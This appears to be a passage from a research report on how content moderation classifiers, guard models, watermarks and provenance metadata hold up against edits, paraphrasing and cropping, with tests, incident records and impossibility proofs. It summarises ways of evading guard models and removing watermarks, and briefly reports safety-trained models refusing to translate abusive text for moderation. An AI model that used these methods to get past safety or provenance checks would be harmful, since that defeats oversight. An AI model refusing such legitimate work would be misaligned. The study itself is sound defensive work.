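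A limit of 0.6 permits visible damage, and few people share photographs as negatives, so the higher figures do not apply to ordinary uploads. The study also left out compression, resizing and cropping, the most common kinds of routine processing. *On the Robustness of Vision-Language Models in Zero-shot Privacy Classification* (2025) tested two general models on a related task, judging whether photographs were private, and both held up well under JPEG compression. Noise affected them more, at worst raising the share of unclear answers from 7% to 33%.

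Alecci and colleagues also tested OpenAI's service on 3,010 images from the sexual, violent and self-harm categories of UnsafeBench. The service flagged only 704 of them before any edit. Converting those 704 to greyscale changed 16% of the verdicts, compared with 4% for the pornographic images. Perhaps a larger share of the 704 were already close to the threshold, but the researchers did not test this. Verdicts changed most often for self-harm images and least often for violent ones.

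The service also flagged 1,337 of 11,605 images from a collection of hateful memes, and converting the images to greyscale changed 14% of those verdicts. This is probably weak evidence about hate detection, because the service checks for hate only in text, according to OpenAI's documentation. It therefore doesn't check for hate in a meme whose message is in the picture, even if no one has edited the meme.

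Alecci and colleagues excluded every image that a service had first judged safe, so none of these results shows whether the edits also caused false alarms. An image near the threshold could therefore affect the results only if its score fell. UnsafeBench measured both kinds of error, but on unedited images. GPT-4V, a general-purpose OpenAI model, missed fewer hateful images than another classifier (14% versus 31%) but wrongly flagged more harmless ones (43% versus 17%).

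### Normalising or translating the input

One defence is to *normalise* the input by converting different versions of the same text to a single form before classification. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and merging the two loses nothing. More aggressive normalisation loses information. If software strips all accents, the Spanish word "año" (year) becomes "ano" (anus), and a harmless message may trigger a filter. Converting romanised Hindi to Devanagari involves guesswork because people spell the same word in several ways.

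Image software can standardise size and colour format, but it cannot restore detail that blur or noise has removed. An operator could instead classify several versions of each picture, but this takes more computing time and, as with fingerprints, raises the risk of false alarms. Alecci and colleagues list preprocessing and repeated checks among the burdens on defenders, but did not measure how many missed images either would catch.

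Translating text into English before classifying it is a more drastic kind of normalisation, and it can improve detection. *Translate, then Detect* compared translation followed by an English classifier with direct classification, using human-labelled abuse data in 17 languages. When no available classifier had been trained on the same kind of data, the best translating system had a higher AUC than direct classification in 13 of 16 languages. Where such a classifier existed, translation did better in only three of seven languages.

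The first comparison somewhat favours translation, because the researchers picked the best of many combinations of translator and classifier. But translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when they used the same classifier throughout. The gains were larger for languages with more web text and better translation systems, so translation may widen the gap between well-served and poorly served languages. The study reports AUC rather than errors at a fixed threshold, so it does not show whether a platform using this method would see more false alarms.

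Translation also adds a step that can fail. Language models with safety training sometimes refused to translate abusive text, so the classifier never received it. The Meta researchers gave Llama 3.1 extra training in translation, which reduced refusals in every language and raised AUC in 11 of 17, mainly those with plentiful data. *X-Guard* (2025) describes a system that adds another step, identifying the language before translating and judging the text. Its evaluation used 500 responses translated into each of 132 languages, so it was unlikely to reveal problems with slang or mixed languages.

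### Training on altered examples

Developers can also add altered examples to the training data with the same labels as the originals. In *MTTM* (2023), an early test of text moderation, altered wording produced error rates of up to 91% in academic classifiers. Retraining on such examples cut the rates to between 0% and 5.9% without reducing accuracy on the original test set. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) found a similar improvement for sound, and using a fifth of the data worked nearly as well. Both studies retrained and tested on the same families of alteration, so the results do not show how the classifiers would handle a new one.

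*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested guard models on paraphrased answers from a language model. One guard model gave a safety score of 0.98 to "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and 0.41 to another polite refusal. Across six guard models, 36% to 75% of the answers first rated confidently unsafe had at least one paraphrase that the same model rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the answers first rated confidently safe had a paraphrase rated unsafe. Each model probably rated only a small number of answers confidently unsafe, so the exact percentages for that group are uncertain.

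The researchers trained each guard model to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. If the *n* paraphrases have scores *p*₁ to *p*ₙ and *t* is the target score for the group, training minimises

(1/*n*) Σ |*p*ᵢ − *t*|.

The choice of target score, *t*, affects which errors the model makes. Using the average score reduced flips the most in many cases, but it pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark with human labels. Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a target that depends on how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases score as much safer than the rest, the target stays near the less safe majority.

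With this target, the average flip rate fell from 45% to 25% for the larger LLaMA Guard model and from 28% to 9% for the larger Granite Guardian. Both models' accuracy on the benchmark rose by about two percentage points. Of the six models, only the smaller Granite Guardian lost accuracy, and the loss was slight.

The results were less favourable for styles absent from the training data, such as legal jargon and imitation Shakespeare. For the larger LLaMA Guard, flips from confidently unsafe to safe fell from 58% to 37%, but flips from confidently safe to unsafe rose from 6% to 10%. For the larger Granite Guardian, flips to safe fell from 20% to 17%, while flips to unsafe rose from 19% to 27%. If the models' first verdicts were right, training reduced misses in unfamiliar styles but increased false alarms.

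*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a way to limit false alarms when extending a classifier's training to new languages. Its developers pair each harmful English example with a similar harmless one and translate both. Each language then has the same balance of harmful and harmless text, so the classifier is less likely to flag text because of its language. To test generalisation, they set aside 10% of the examples in well-resourced languages and up to 70% in the least resourced ones, which leaves less training data where it is scarcest. They also require Hindi translations to use Devanagari, so the translated data would not fill the gap that Sabadin and colleagues found in romanised Hindi.

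### Judging the answer as well as the request

A service that runs an AI model can check the model's answers as well as users' requests. If a filter misses a dangerous request because of its unusual spelling, the answer may still contain the dangerous information in ordinary prose. The service has to pay for the second check and either delay the answer or be ready to interrupt it. The second check can also cause more false alarms. If each check wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations, the two together may flag up to 4%.

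Judging answers can be at least as hard as judging requests. *SingGuard* explains that the classifier must recognise harmful assistance and technical jargon, as well as harmful intent. In its developers' own tests, *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) had F1 scores for requests of 84 on text and 92 on tests involving images, compared with 75 and 71 for answers. The test sets and model sizes differed, so the task itself may account for only part of this gap.

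Developers report large gains over earlier guard models. The larger version of *SingGuard* had an F1 score of 89 on RTP-LX, a collection of toxic prompts in many languages, while the large Qwen3Guard model scored 52 in its looser setting, which flags less text. GuardReasoner-Omni averaged 92 across several benchmarks of requests involving images, compared with 76 for the earlier GuardReasoner-VL. These scores do not measure how much an answer check adds to a request check, which depends on how often both checks fail on the same conversation.

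The case for a second check is clearer in image editing, because a request includes both an instruction and a picture. *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) found that the editing systems of Gemini and GPT responded mainly to unsafe text and much less to unsafe pictures. Checking the finished image could catch harmful content from either source. The service would still need a policy for harmless edits to harmful pictures, such as brightening a violent photograph. Such an edit may create no new harm, but refusing it could keep the service from helping to spread the image.

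## Outside tests and incident records of deployed systems

Journalists and fact-checkers cannot inspect commercial detectors, so they test them by uploading files and recording the results. Their tests are usually much smaller than the benchmarks in earlier sections, but they cover the products people actually use, including their settings and faults. In July 2026, Reuters found that Meta's detector missed more than half of Meta's own AI pictures after a large crop. In other tests, social platforms discarded signed metadata from ordinary uploads.

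### Cropped pictures from Meta's Muse Image

Meta launched its image generator Muse Image in early July 2026 and previewed a public detector the same week. The detector looks for Content Seal, an invisible watermark in every picture the generator makes. In a post on X on 7 July, Meta (2026) wrote that the watermark "stays intact through cropping, compression, and resizing". Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video* quotes the company's launch announcement, which made the same claim about screenshots.

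Three days later, Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*, reported Reuters' test of the detector on 40 Muse Image pictures. The detector recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 of them (55%) after Reuters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their original size. Meta replied that the tool was a preview, and that it had designed the watermark to survive common edits but heavy cropping might destroy the signal.

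Reuters tested the same pictures before and after the edit, so cropping almost certainly caused the failures. The exact failure rate is much less certain. If the true miss rate for such crops is *p*, the share missed in a random sample of 40 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40). A 95% interval contains every value of *p* that satisfies

|0.55 − *p*| ≤ 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/40),

which is about 40% to 69%. By the same method, the perfect result on the originals is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 9%.

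This interval accounts only for chance in which pictures Reuters tested. The severity of the crops is also unclear, because Reuters did not say whether "size" meant area. A picture cropped to half its width and half its height keeps a quarter of its area.

AI or Not, a company that sells a rival detector, ran a similar test. According to its press release, Meta's tool recognised 36 of 102 cropped pictures, or 35%, compared with 45% in Reuters' test. The company has an interest in Meta's tool doing badly, but chance could explain the difference between the two results.

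The press release also shows that detection varied with the subject of the picture. Meta's tool recognised 9.6% of cropped landscapes and scenes (5 of 52) but 62.0% of cropped portraits, food and objects (31 of 50), a gap far too large to be chance. A tester who used mostly portraits could therefore report a much better result for the same detector. AI or Not adds that its own product recognised more than 96% of every cropped batch, but that figure means little without a false-match rate on real photographs.

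Reuters' result is within the range that laboratory tests of published watermarks suggest. In these tests, cropping a picture to a quarter of its area completely erased the messages of two watermarks, while two others kept more than 80% of their bits. Meta told Engadget that Muse Image uses a proprietary version of Content Seal, so outsiders cannot check which of these designs it resembles.

A detector can recognise some cropped pictures and miss others even if the crop weakens the signal about equally in all of them. Suppose a watermark carries 256 bits and the detector requires 167 to match, as in the PixelSeal example earlier. If each bit has a 70% chance of matching after a crop, independently of the others, about 96% of pictures pass. At 65%, about half pass, and at 60%, only about 5% do. A slightly larger crop can therefore make a reliable detector unreliable. Meta has not published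 Content Seal's threshold, so this is only a possible explanation of the 55%.

Meta's claim and Reuters' finding can both be accurate because "cropping" covers everything from trimming an edge to removing most of a picture. They may also be averages over different sets of pictures. If 10% of the pictures people check have been cropped as heavily as Reuters' were, and the detector misses 55% of those and none of the rest, it misses only 5.5% overall. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great improvement on catching none. Still, Meta's original statement set no limit on the size of the crop, and the company mentioned heavy cropping only after Reuters asked about it.

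The missing qualification matters most when the detector finds nothing. According to Meta's guidance, quoted by Engadget, a negative result means it is "unlikely" that Meta AI processed the image. If a fact-checker submitted 200 heavily cropped pictures, 100 of them from Muse Image, the tool would miss 55 of the Muse pictures at Reuters' miss rate. If it made no false matches, it would also return negative results for the other 100, so 55 of the 155 negative results, more than a third, would be wrong. Engadget also found that the tool could not identify pictures from Meta's earlier models, which is another reason not to treat a negative result as evidence that a picture is real.

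Engadget's own trial was more favourable to Meta. The tool found the watermark in new pictures, edited pictures and screenshots until the reporter reached a daily limit on checks.

### SynthID in public use

Outside tests have generally been more favorable to SynthID, Google's watermark. Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (29 July 2026) concludes that the watermark is hard to break but does not solve the problem of AI misinformation. *Le filigrane SynthID de Google est difficile à contourner*, a French article, also describes the watermark as particularly resistant to edits and compression. It gives poor compatibility between platforms as one reason the watermark does not solve misinformation. These accounts agree with the benchmark by Google's engineers, in which SynthID-O survived nearly every ordinary edit.

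Ars Technica and Reuters did not run the same test, so their reports are not a sound basis for ranking SynthID and Content Seal. Even a very durable watermark can fail many times at Google's scale. Ars Technica reports that people had used Google's tools to make more than 100 billion images and videos by spring 2026. If each went through one ordinary edit and the watermark survived 99.9% of the time, more than 100 million would still lose it.

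Google's SynthID watermark has survived ordinary sharing in at least one prominent case. In July 2026, a fake picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in hospital spread on Reddit and X. According to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*, the fact-checking site Snopes found the watermark in the picture on 8 July and concluded it was AI-generated. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared them across several platforms.

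In a 2026 overview of company detectors, the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, reports that the SynthID detector did not recognise a photograph of a screen showing a picture made with Google AI. This is a single observation without a failure rate, and photographing a screen is a harder test than taking a screenshot.

A detector can also wrongly flag real pictures. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that Google's tool labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation. A wrong label on a politician's photograph could do a lot of damage. These five cases can't be used to estimate a false-match rate, because Full Fact reported apparent errors and did not test a random sample of real photographs.

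Some errors come from the software around the detector. Many people check for SynthID by uploading a file to Gemini, Google's chatbot, and asking about it. Lead Stories (2026), another fact-checking site, noticed that when a user uploaded a different file in the same conversation, Gemini kept repeating its result for the first one. Google told the site on 16 July that it had fixed the problem. Until then, a user could have received a wrong answer about a picture whose watermark was intact.

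Google launched a separate website for these checks on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Novak (2026), in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*, notes that the site recognises only images made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Novak also used Gemini to generate a picture of Donald Trump and the politician Ken Paxton with a McDonald's mascot. Gemini's response correctly identified AI involvement but wrongly described the picture as a real photograph of the two men to which someone had added the mascot, when the entire scene was AI-generated.

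Two months earlier, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, and the human rights organisation WITNESS had examined 13 companies whose products generate images, video or audio. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator. A detector fell short of this standard if it missed a single image, so the result does not show how often the other five fail. The findings do show that coverage is a problem, apart from how well watermarks survive editing.

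### What platforms do with signed metadata

Signed metadata can disappear even if the picture does not change. The Washington Post tested this in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that it carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings.

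None of the eight platforms kept the credentials or let users see them. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip might not be real. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI and appeared in a description that viewers had to open. A test with one clip cannot show how the platforms treated other formats or files from other generators. But a platform normally processes similar uploads in the same way, so one clip is better evidence here than one picture would be in a watermark test.

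The reporters had made no attempt to hide the video's origin. The credentials disappeared during routine processing by the platforms. Some of the platforms' owners help run the coalition behind the standard. Meta (2025) acknowledges in an article on video watermarking that re-encoding or editing a video can remove its metadata. The Decoder found that a Sora video kept its credentials when a user saved it with the site's download button, but lost them when the user saved it through the browser.

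People also remove marks on purpose. The Post mentions online services that erase Sora's visible logo, and the EBU reports tools whose makers claim to remove SynthID. A file stripped of metadata on purpose may look the same as one that a platform stripped automatically, so missing metadata is not evidence of an attempt to deceive. Some AI files never had metadata. According to the Post, the version of Sora for software developers added neither a visible watermark nor Content Credentials.

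A platform can read the metadata during an upload, show users a label, and then discard the metadata, so auditing labels is different from checking whether the credentials survived, as the Post did. In October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

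Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI, and reported that every platform except Instagram had improved since October. IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, explained many of the remaining failures by comparing how the generators write their metadata with how the platforms read it. The table combines the two accounts.

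| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Whose content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All of Google's and OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

Meta wrote its AI label in an ordinary metadata field, while Google and OpenAI put theirs inside a signed C2PA record. LinkedIn read the signed record but not the ordinary field, and Instagram seemed to do the opposite. Pinterest read both, but its software could not interpret Google's more complex version of the record.

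LinkedIn labelled all of the test content from two companies and none from the third, so the 67% figure is not the chance that a typical AI picture would get a label there. Indicator also found that results varied with the upload device. These failures should be much easier to fix than a watermark that breaks after a crop, because the information was often still in the file. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the label in both places. Platforms would also need to read both.

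The two audits used different samples, so the change between them is only a rough measure of progress. Both tested files from major companies that had promised to mark their output. Many other generators add no marks, so the share of all AI content that gets a label is probably lower than the audits found.

### Copies of the Christchurch video

Unlike the testers above, nobody in a real incident has a complete list of the files a system should recognise. On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. The company soon had a fingerprint of the original video, but people kept uploading copies that its matching system did not recognise.

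Facebook reported removing about 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, including more than 1.2 million that it blocked during upload. Up to 300,000 copies therefore got through before the company removed them. Facebook also identified more than 800 visually distinct variants. Some people had deliberately altered copies to defeat detection, while others shared versions they had found elsewhere.

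A variant that differed too much from the registered ones could get through until someone found it and added its fingerprint. With more than 800 variants, reviewers had to repeat this work many times while the video spread.

Facebook blocked 1.2 million copies during upload, which is 80% of the 1.5 million it eventually found. This share is not a reliable detection rate for the filter, because the total excludes copies that Facebook never found. If there were another 500,000 of these, the share blocked during upload would be 60%. The 80% figure also combines different causes of failure, since some copies may have appeared before Facebook had registered a suitable fingerprint.

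Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017, and its members already shared a database of fingerprints before the Christchurch attack. Afterwards, the forum created a protocol for alerting members to footage of an ongoing attack and quickly sharing its fingerprints. It also became an independent organisation, and later extended the database to other material, such as attackers' manifestos. These changes help members block a variant sooner after another member finds it, but they don't make the fingerprints more tolerant of edits or help sites that have no access to the database.

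Like Facebook's figures, public incident databases usually miss copies that nobody recognises. They can also make one piece of evidence look like several. For example, the OECD incident monitor's entry *Meta's AI Image Detector Fails to Identify Cropped AI-Generated Images* (2026) is based on Reuters' test, so it does not independently confirm the result.

A platform could estimate how much its filter misses by having people review a random sample of all uploads, flagged or not. This is expensive when the target is rare, because the sample must be very large. If one upload in 10,000 were a copy of a banned video, a sample of 100,000 would contain only about ten copies, too few to estimate the detection rate precisely.

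## Proofs of what watermarks and detectors cannot survive

Each failure described so far involved a particular system, and a better design might have avoided it. Researchers have also proved limits that apply to every watermark or detector of a given kind. These proofs depend on assumptions about the content, the edits or the adversary, and most of the disagreement is about whether those assumptions hold in practice.

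### Chains of small edits

A detector whose answer never changes after a small edit must flag every picture or none, if changing one colour value of one pixel by one step counts as a small edit. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values with 256 levels each, so about 200 million such steps are enough to turn any picture into any other. If no step changes the answer, any two pictures must get the same answer, even if one is marked and the other is not. The same argument works for text if adding, removing or replacing one word counts as a small edit.

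A useful detector therefore has to give different answers for some pairs of nearly identical items. The argument does not show how often ordinary files fall into such pairs. A designer can also avoid the contradiction by guaranteeing less. For example, a guarantee might cover changes to up to 10% of the words in a text, counted from the version the model wrote. It would not cover further edits to a copy that had already changed by 10%, so it would not extend along the whole chain. A useful detector's guarantee must specify which edits it covers, how large they can be and which version they are counted from.

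### *Watermarks in the Sand*

A designer might prefer to set the limit by quality, and promise that a watermark will survive unless the edits make the content worse. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, call such a watermark *strong*. A *weak* watermark only resists a specified set of edits. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if an adversary can do the following:

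- **Judge quality.** The adversary can tell whether an edited response to a prompt is at least as good as the original. Zhang and colleagues argue that checking a response is no harder than writing one, so the watermarked model could itself act as the judge.
- **Make small changes that keep the quality.** Each attempt, such as replacing a phrase, must succeed with at least some fixed probability ε. This can be well below one half, because the adversary discards the failures.
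- **Wander widely.** Repeated changes must be able to lead from any good response to any other. After enough of them, the result must hardly depend on the starting point. The number of changes this takes is the *mixing time*, *t*.

The adversary in the proof keeps making small changes and accepts each one that does not lower the quality. After *t* accepted changes, which take on the order of *t*/ε attempts, the response is practically a random draw from all the good ones. Neither the changes nor the quality checks use the watermark's secret key, so the detector will flag the result only about as often as it flags unrelated text, which is its false-match rate. The adversary does not even need to know which watermark the model uses. The simpler version of the theorem guarantees success only about 45% of the time when the false-match rate is 10%, but a longer version brings this close to 90%.

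This proof allows the adversary to change the meaning of the watermarked content. That is enough for a student who starts with a watermarked essay and can submit any other essay that would earn the same grade. But the theorem does not guarantee that someone who wants to spread one particular fake photograph can remove its watermark and keep what it shows.

The premises do not hold for a prompt with only one good answer, such as a set of equations to solve. But a watermark cannot work there either, because the model has no choices in which to hide it.

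Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on three text watermarks. For the green-list watermark, the average detection score fell from 6.2 to 1.6 standard deviations, just below the threshold for a 5% false-match rate. Many texts were probably still above that threshold, though few would have reached the stricter threshold of 4. The other two watermarks weakened similarly. An AI judge rated the edited texts slightly lower than the originals, by 0.07 to 0.09 on a scale from −1 to 1. The method also worked on two image watermarks, with quality losses of 0.09 and 0.14.

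### Objections to the premises

In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested how far repeated edits move a text from its starting point. They took two responses to the same prompt, edited one up to hundreds of times, and asked a language model which of the two the result came from. If the edits had removed all trace of the starting response, the model would have been right about half the time. It was right in 98.8% of 4,555 tests, and two stronger models resolved the rest.

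This is good evidence that the edits did not come close to a random draw, but it does not show that the watermarks survived. A story can lose the pattern of word choices that carried the watermark and still have a plot that reveals its origin. The proof shows that thorough mixing is enough to remove a watermark, but not that it is necessary.

Harel-Canada and colleagues also question whether small edits can connect all good responses. They imagine turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings* one edit at a time. The halfway versions would probably be muddled, and a strict judge would reject them. Good responses may therefore fall into groups that small edits can't connect, although larger edits or brief drops in quality could. An adversary only needs to find an unmarked response in the same group, but a watermark tied to meaning might cover most of that group.

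The premise about judging quality was also poorly supported. Human annotators compared 795 edited texts with their originals, and the best automated judge reached an F1 score of only 77.4% against their verdicts. The judge's errors accumulate over many edits.

Harel-Canada and colleagues attacked three watermarks with seven editing methods. On average, the attacks removed the watermark from 26% of texts, or 10% after an adjustment for cases where human reviewers found that quality had dropped. Several of the 21 combinations of watermark and method removed almost no watermarks, while the most successful removed 75%, or 49% after the adjustment. An adversary who can experiment would choose a successful method, so the 10% average probably understates the risk. The adjustment is also imprecise, because ten volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts per combination.

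Another objection is that these attacks are slow. One method took 213 seconds per edit, or about six hours for a text that needs 100 edits. But the computation required can fall quickly. *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* (2026) also found the original image attack inefficient, but reports that a simplified version worked far better with a fraction of the computation.

These objections apply to the tools of 2025 and do not refute the theorem. Zhang and colleagues expect their premises to become easier to meet as models improve, and Harel-Canada and colleagues accept that better judges could make the attacks practical. An adversary with an equally capable, unwatermarked model does not need the attack, since that model can write a new response.

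Keeping the detector private does not prevent this attack, because the adversary never queries it. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) considers adversaries who can query the detector, and proves that its answers reveal one watermark's secret transformation only up to a random rotation.

### Pseudorandom codes and the 1 − 1/*q* limit

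The theorem in *Watermarks in the Sand* does not specify how much editing a watermark can survive. A later theorem quantifies this for watermarks that hide a string of symbols.

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) introduced error-correcting codes made of strings, called *codewords*, that look random to anyone without the key. A generative model uses random numbers to choose its words or to start a picture. Software can replace these numbers with a codeword, and no feasible test without the key will distinguish the output from unmarked output. To detect the watermark, someone with the key estimates the numbers from the finished text or picture and checks whether they are close enough to a codeword.

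Christ and Gunn's text watermark survives cropping, and it survives random substitutions and deletions that affect a constant fraction of the text. Its secrecy rests on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that any robust watermark that nobody can detect without the key must contain a pseudorandom code. The theory is less complete for edits that insert and delete symbols, and *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) calls it "far from satisfactory".

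Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, prove how much independent corruption such a watermark can survive. If the code uses *q* different symbols, the limit is a share of

1 − 1/*q*.

This is half for bits and three quarters for a code with four symbols.

The proof uses an adversary who replaces every symbol with one chosen at random from an alphabet of *q* symbols. Each new symbol matches the old one with probability 1/*q*, so about 1 − 1/*q* of the symbols change. The result is a random string that is independent of the codeword. A detector that reliably flagged such strings as marked would also flag nearly every random string that never carried a watermark, and these false positives would make it useless.

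This argument does not depend on the adversary's computing power or on how well the key is hidden. It also applies to poor detectors. A detector that wrongly flags at most a share *c* of random strings will miss at least about 1 − *c* of the corrupted codewords.

The theorem shows that no code can survive *every* kind of independent corruption above the limit, but a code may still survive particular kinds. For example, flipping every bit exceeds the limit, but a verifier could undo it by flipping the bits back.

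A simple construction shows that the limit is tight. The secret key is a random string of 1,000 bits that also serves as the codeword, and the detector accepts any string that differs from it in at most 400 bits. An unrelated random string differs in 500 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, so it passes less than once in a billion tries. A copy with 30% of its bits flipped at random differs in about 300 bits and almost always passes. With a long enough string, the detector can tolerate any fixed share of flipped bits below one half. Francati and colleagues do not propose this as a practical watermark.

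The limit depends heavily on the number of symbols. If a code treated each of 50,000 tokens as a separate symbol, the limit would be 99.998%, which is hardly a restriction. The theorem therefore matters most for watermarks that hide bits.

### A crop that flipped half the signs

Francati and colleagues also tested an image watermark by Gunn, Zhao and Song that uses a pseudorandom code. The image generator starts from 16,384 random numbers, called a *latent*, and gradually turns them into a picture. The watermark sets the sign of each number according to a codeword. To read the watermark, software approximately reverses the generation process to recover the signs. About 10% of them come out wrong even when the image hasn't been edited.

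| Edit | Share of signs flipped |
|---|---|
| None | About 10% |
| Shrinking the picture and enlarging it again | 12% |
| Cropping and filling the border with black | 17% |
| Noise, blur and colour adjustments | At most 26% |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 32% |
| Slight crop, resized to the original dimensions | About 50% |

The watermark survived the noise, blur, colour adjustments and compression, even when the damage was easy to see. But detection failed in all of more than a thousand trials after a slight crop and resize that left the picture looking almost the same.

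Francati and colleagues attribute this to resizing, which recalculates every pixel, but their other results suggest that the cause is movement of the picture's content. Shrinking the picture and enlarging it again also recalculates every pixel, and filling the border with black also follows a crop, but neither edit moves the remaining content or has the same effect. The slight crop followed by resizing does move it, so the software reads each sign from the wrong place, much as PDQ and TrustMark do after a crop.

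The experiment reached the theorem's error rate with a different kind of corruption, as the researchers acknowledge. The theorem concerns random changes to each symbol independently, while a crop moves everything in a regular way. A detector that could estimate the movement might reverse it and recover most of the signs, which no detector could do after random corruption.

The loss may not have been complete. In the researchers' detailed example, 48.07% of the signs had flipped. Unrelated pictures would average 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, so this copy was almost five standard deviations closer to its codeword than chance would predict. A verifier who had stored that picture's codeword might still have recognised the copy by counting matching signs. The watermark's decoder has a harder task because it has to find the codeword using only the key.

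The failure of one watermark therefore does not prove that all watermarks must fail. The earlier benchmarks include watermarks that survived much larger crops. Abud and colleagues found that recent designs generally offered a much better balance between robustness and visible damage than early ones. They also describe a separate synchronisation method that designers can add to any watermark.

Watermarks in the latent may have a more general weakness, however. *On the Intrinsic Limited Robustness of Latent-Based Watermarking* (2026) proves that such a watermark survives any transformation whose strength, in a technical sense, is at most

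*R*/(*L*₁*L*₂) − 1.

Here *R* describes how much disturbance of the latent the watermark tolerates, and *L*₁ and *L*₂ bound how much generating a picture and recovering its latent can magnify small changes. Greater magnification shrinks the guarantee. The formula guarantees that the watermark survives changes below the limit, but it does not prove that larger changes destroy it. The paper also questions whether latent-based watermarks have a long-term future, partly because a stronger signal lowers picture quality.

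### How well any text detector can do

Detectors that use no watermark have a different limit, which depends on how closely AI writing resembles human writing. The *total variation distance* (TV) between two sources of text is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of texts. For example, if 65% of AI sentences and 35% of human sentences have a certain feature, and no other feature separates the two better, the TV is 0.3. It is 0 if the sources are identical and 1 if they never produce the same text.

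Every detector flags some set of texts, so its detection rate can exceed its false-match rate by at most the TV. With a TV of 0.3 and a false-match rate of 1%, even a perfect design detects at most 31% of AI texts. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, use this to limit the AUC (also called AUROC), the measure of how well a detector separates two groups. If *x* is the false-match rate, the detection rate is at most *x* + TV and can never exceed 1. The AUC is the average detection rate over all values of *x* from 0 to 1, so

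AUC ≤ ∫₀¹ min(*x* + TV, 1) d*x* = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

If the total variation distance (TV) between AI and human text is 0.3, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.045 = 0.755. Detecting 90% of AI texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts requires a TV of at least 0.89.

Sadasivan and colleagues show that this bound cannot be tightened in general, because for any kind of human writing, a detector could reach it exactly with some possible AI source. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) expresses the same limit as an error rate. If half of the texts come from an AI, the best possible detector misclassifies ½(1 − TV) of them, or 35% when TV is 0.3.

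The bound does not show how close AI writing is to human writing today. Sadasivan and colleagues found that the estimated total variation distance between the two shrank as GPT-2 models grew, but they explain that the true distance is extremely difficult to measure from a limited sample of texts. A successful detector is evidence of a large distance, so Pangram's near-zero error rates in the 2025 comparison imply that the distance was close to 1 for the medium and long passages in that test.

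The TV distance also differs between groups of writers, a problem that *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) examines. The bound applies to each group separately. If the TV distance between AI writing and one group of students' essays is only 0.1, a detector that catches 90% of AI essays must wrongly flag at least 80% of that group's essays. The average false-match rate across all students can still be low if the group is small.

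The bound barely limits detection of watermarked text, because the watermark makes the text very different from human text for anyone with the key. But the bound applies again once the text is paraphrased. A watermark detector can flag a larger share of machine paraphrases than of human ones, but the difference can be at most the TV between the two kinds of paraphrase. If a machine paraphrases a passage just as people would, the detector must either miss machine paraphrases or falsely flag human ones.

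Sadasivan and colleagues tested the green-list watermark on passages of about 300 tokens. A single paraphrase reduced detection from 99.8% to 81% with one paraphrasing model and to 55% with another. Five successive paraphrases by the first model reduced it to below 20%. Human raters scored 70% of the first model's paraphrases highly for preserving the content.

Repeated paraphrasing can also introduce errors. In one of the paper's examples, a sports report described the Irish women's under-19 team's wins over Bulgaria and Greece. By the third rewrite, the team was Northern Ireland's and the wins were over Spain and Scotland.

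Kirchenbauer and colleagues objected to the bound because computers choose words with pseudorandom numbers, which a formula computes from a short starting value called a *seed*. A model can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of all possible texts, so its TV from human writing is technically almost 1. Sadasivan and colleagues replied that no efficient detector can exploit this without the seed, so the bound still holds with a negligible correction. A watermark's key gives the detector the kind of information that the seed would.

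### Longer samples

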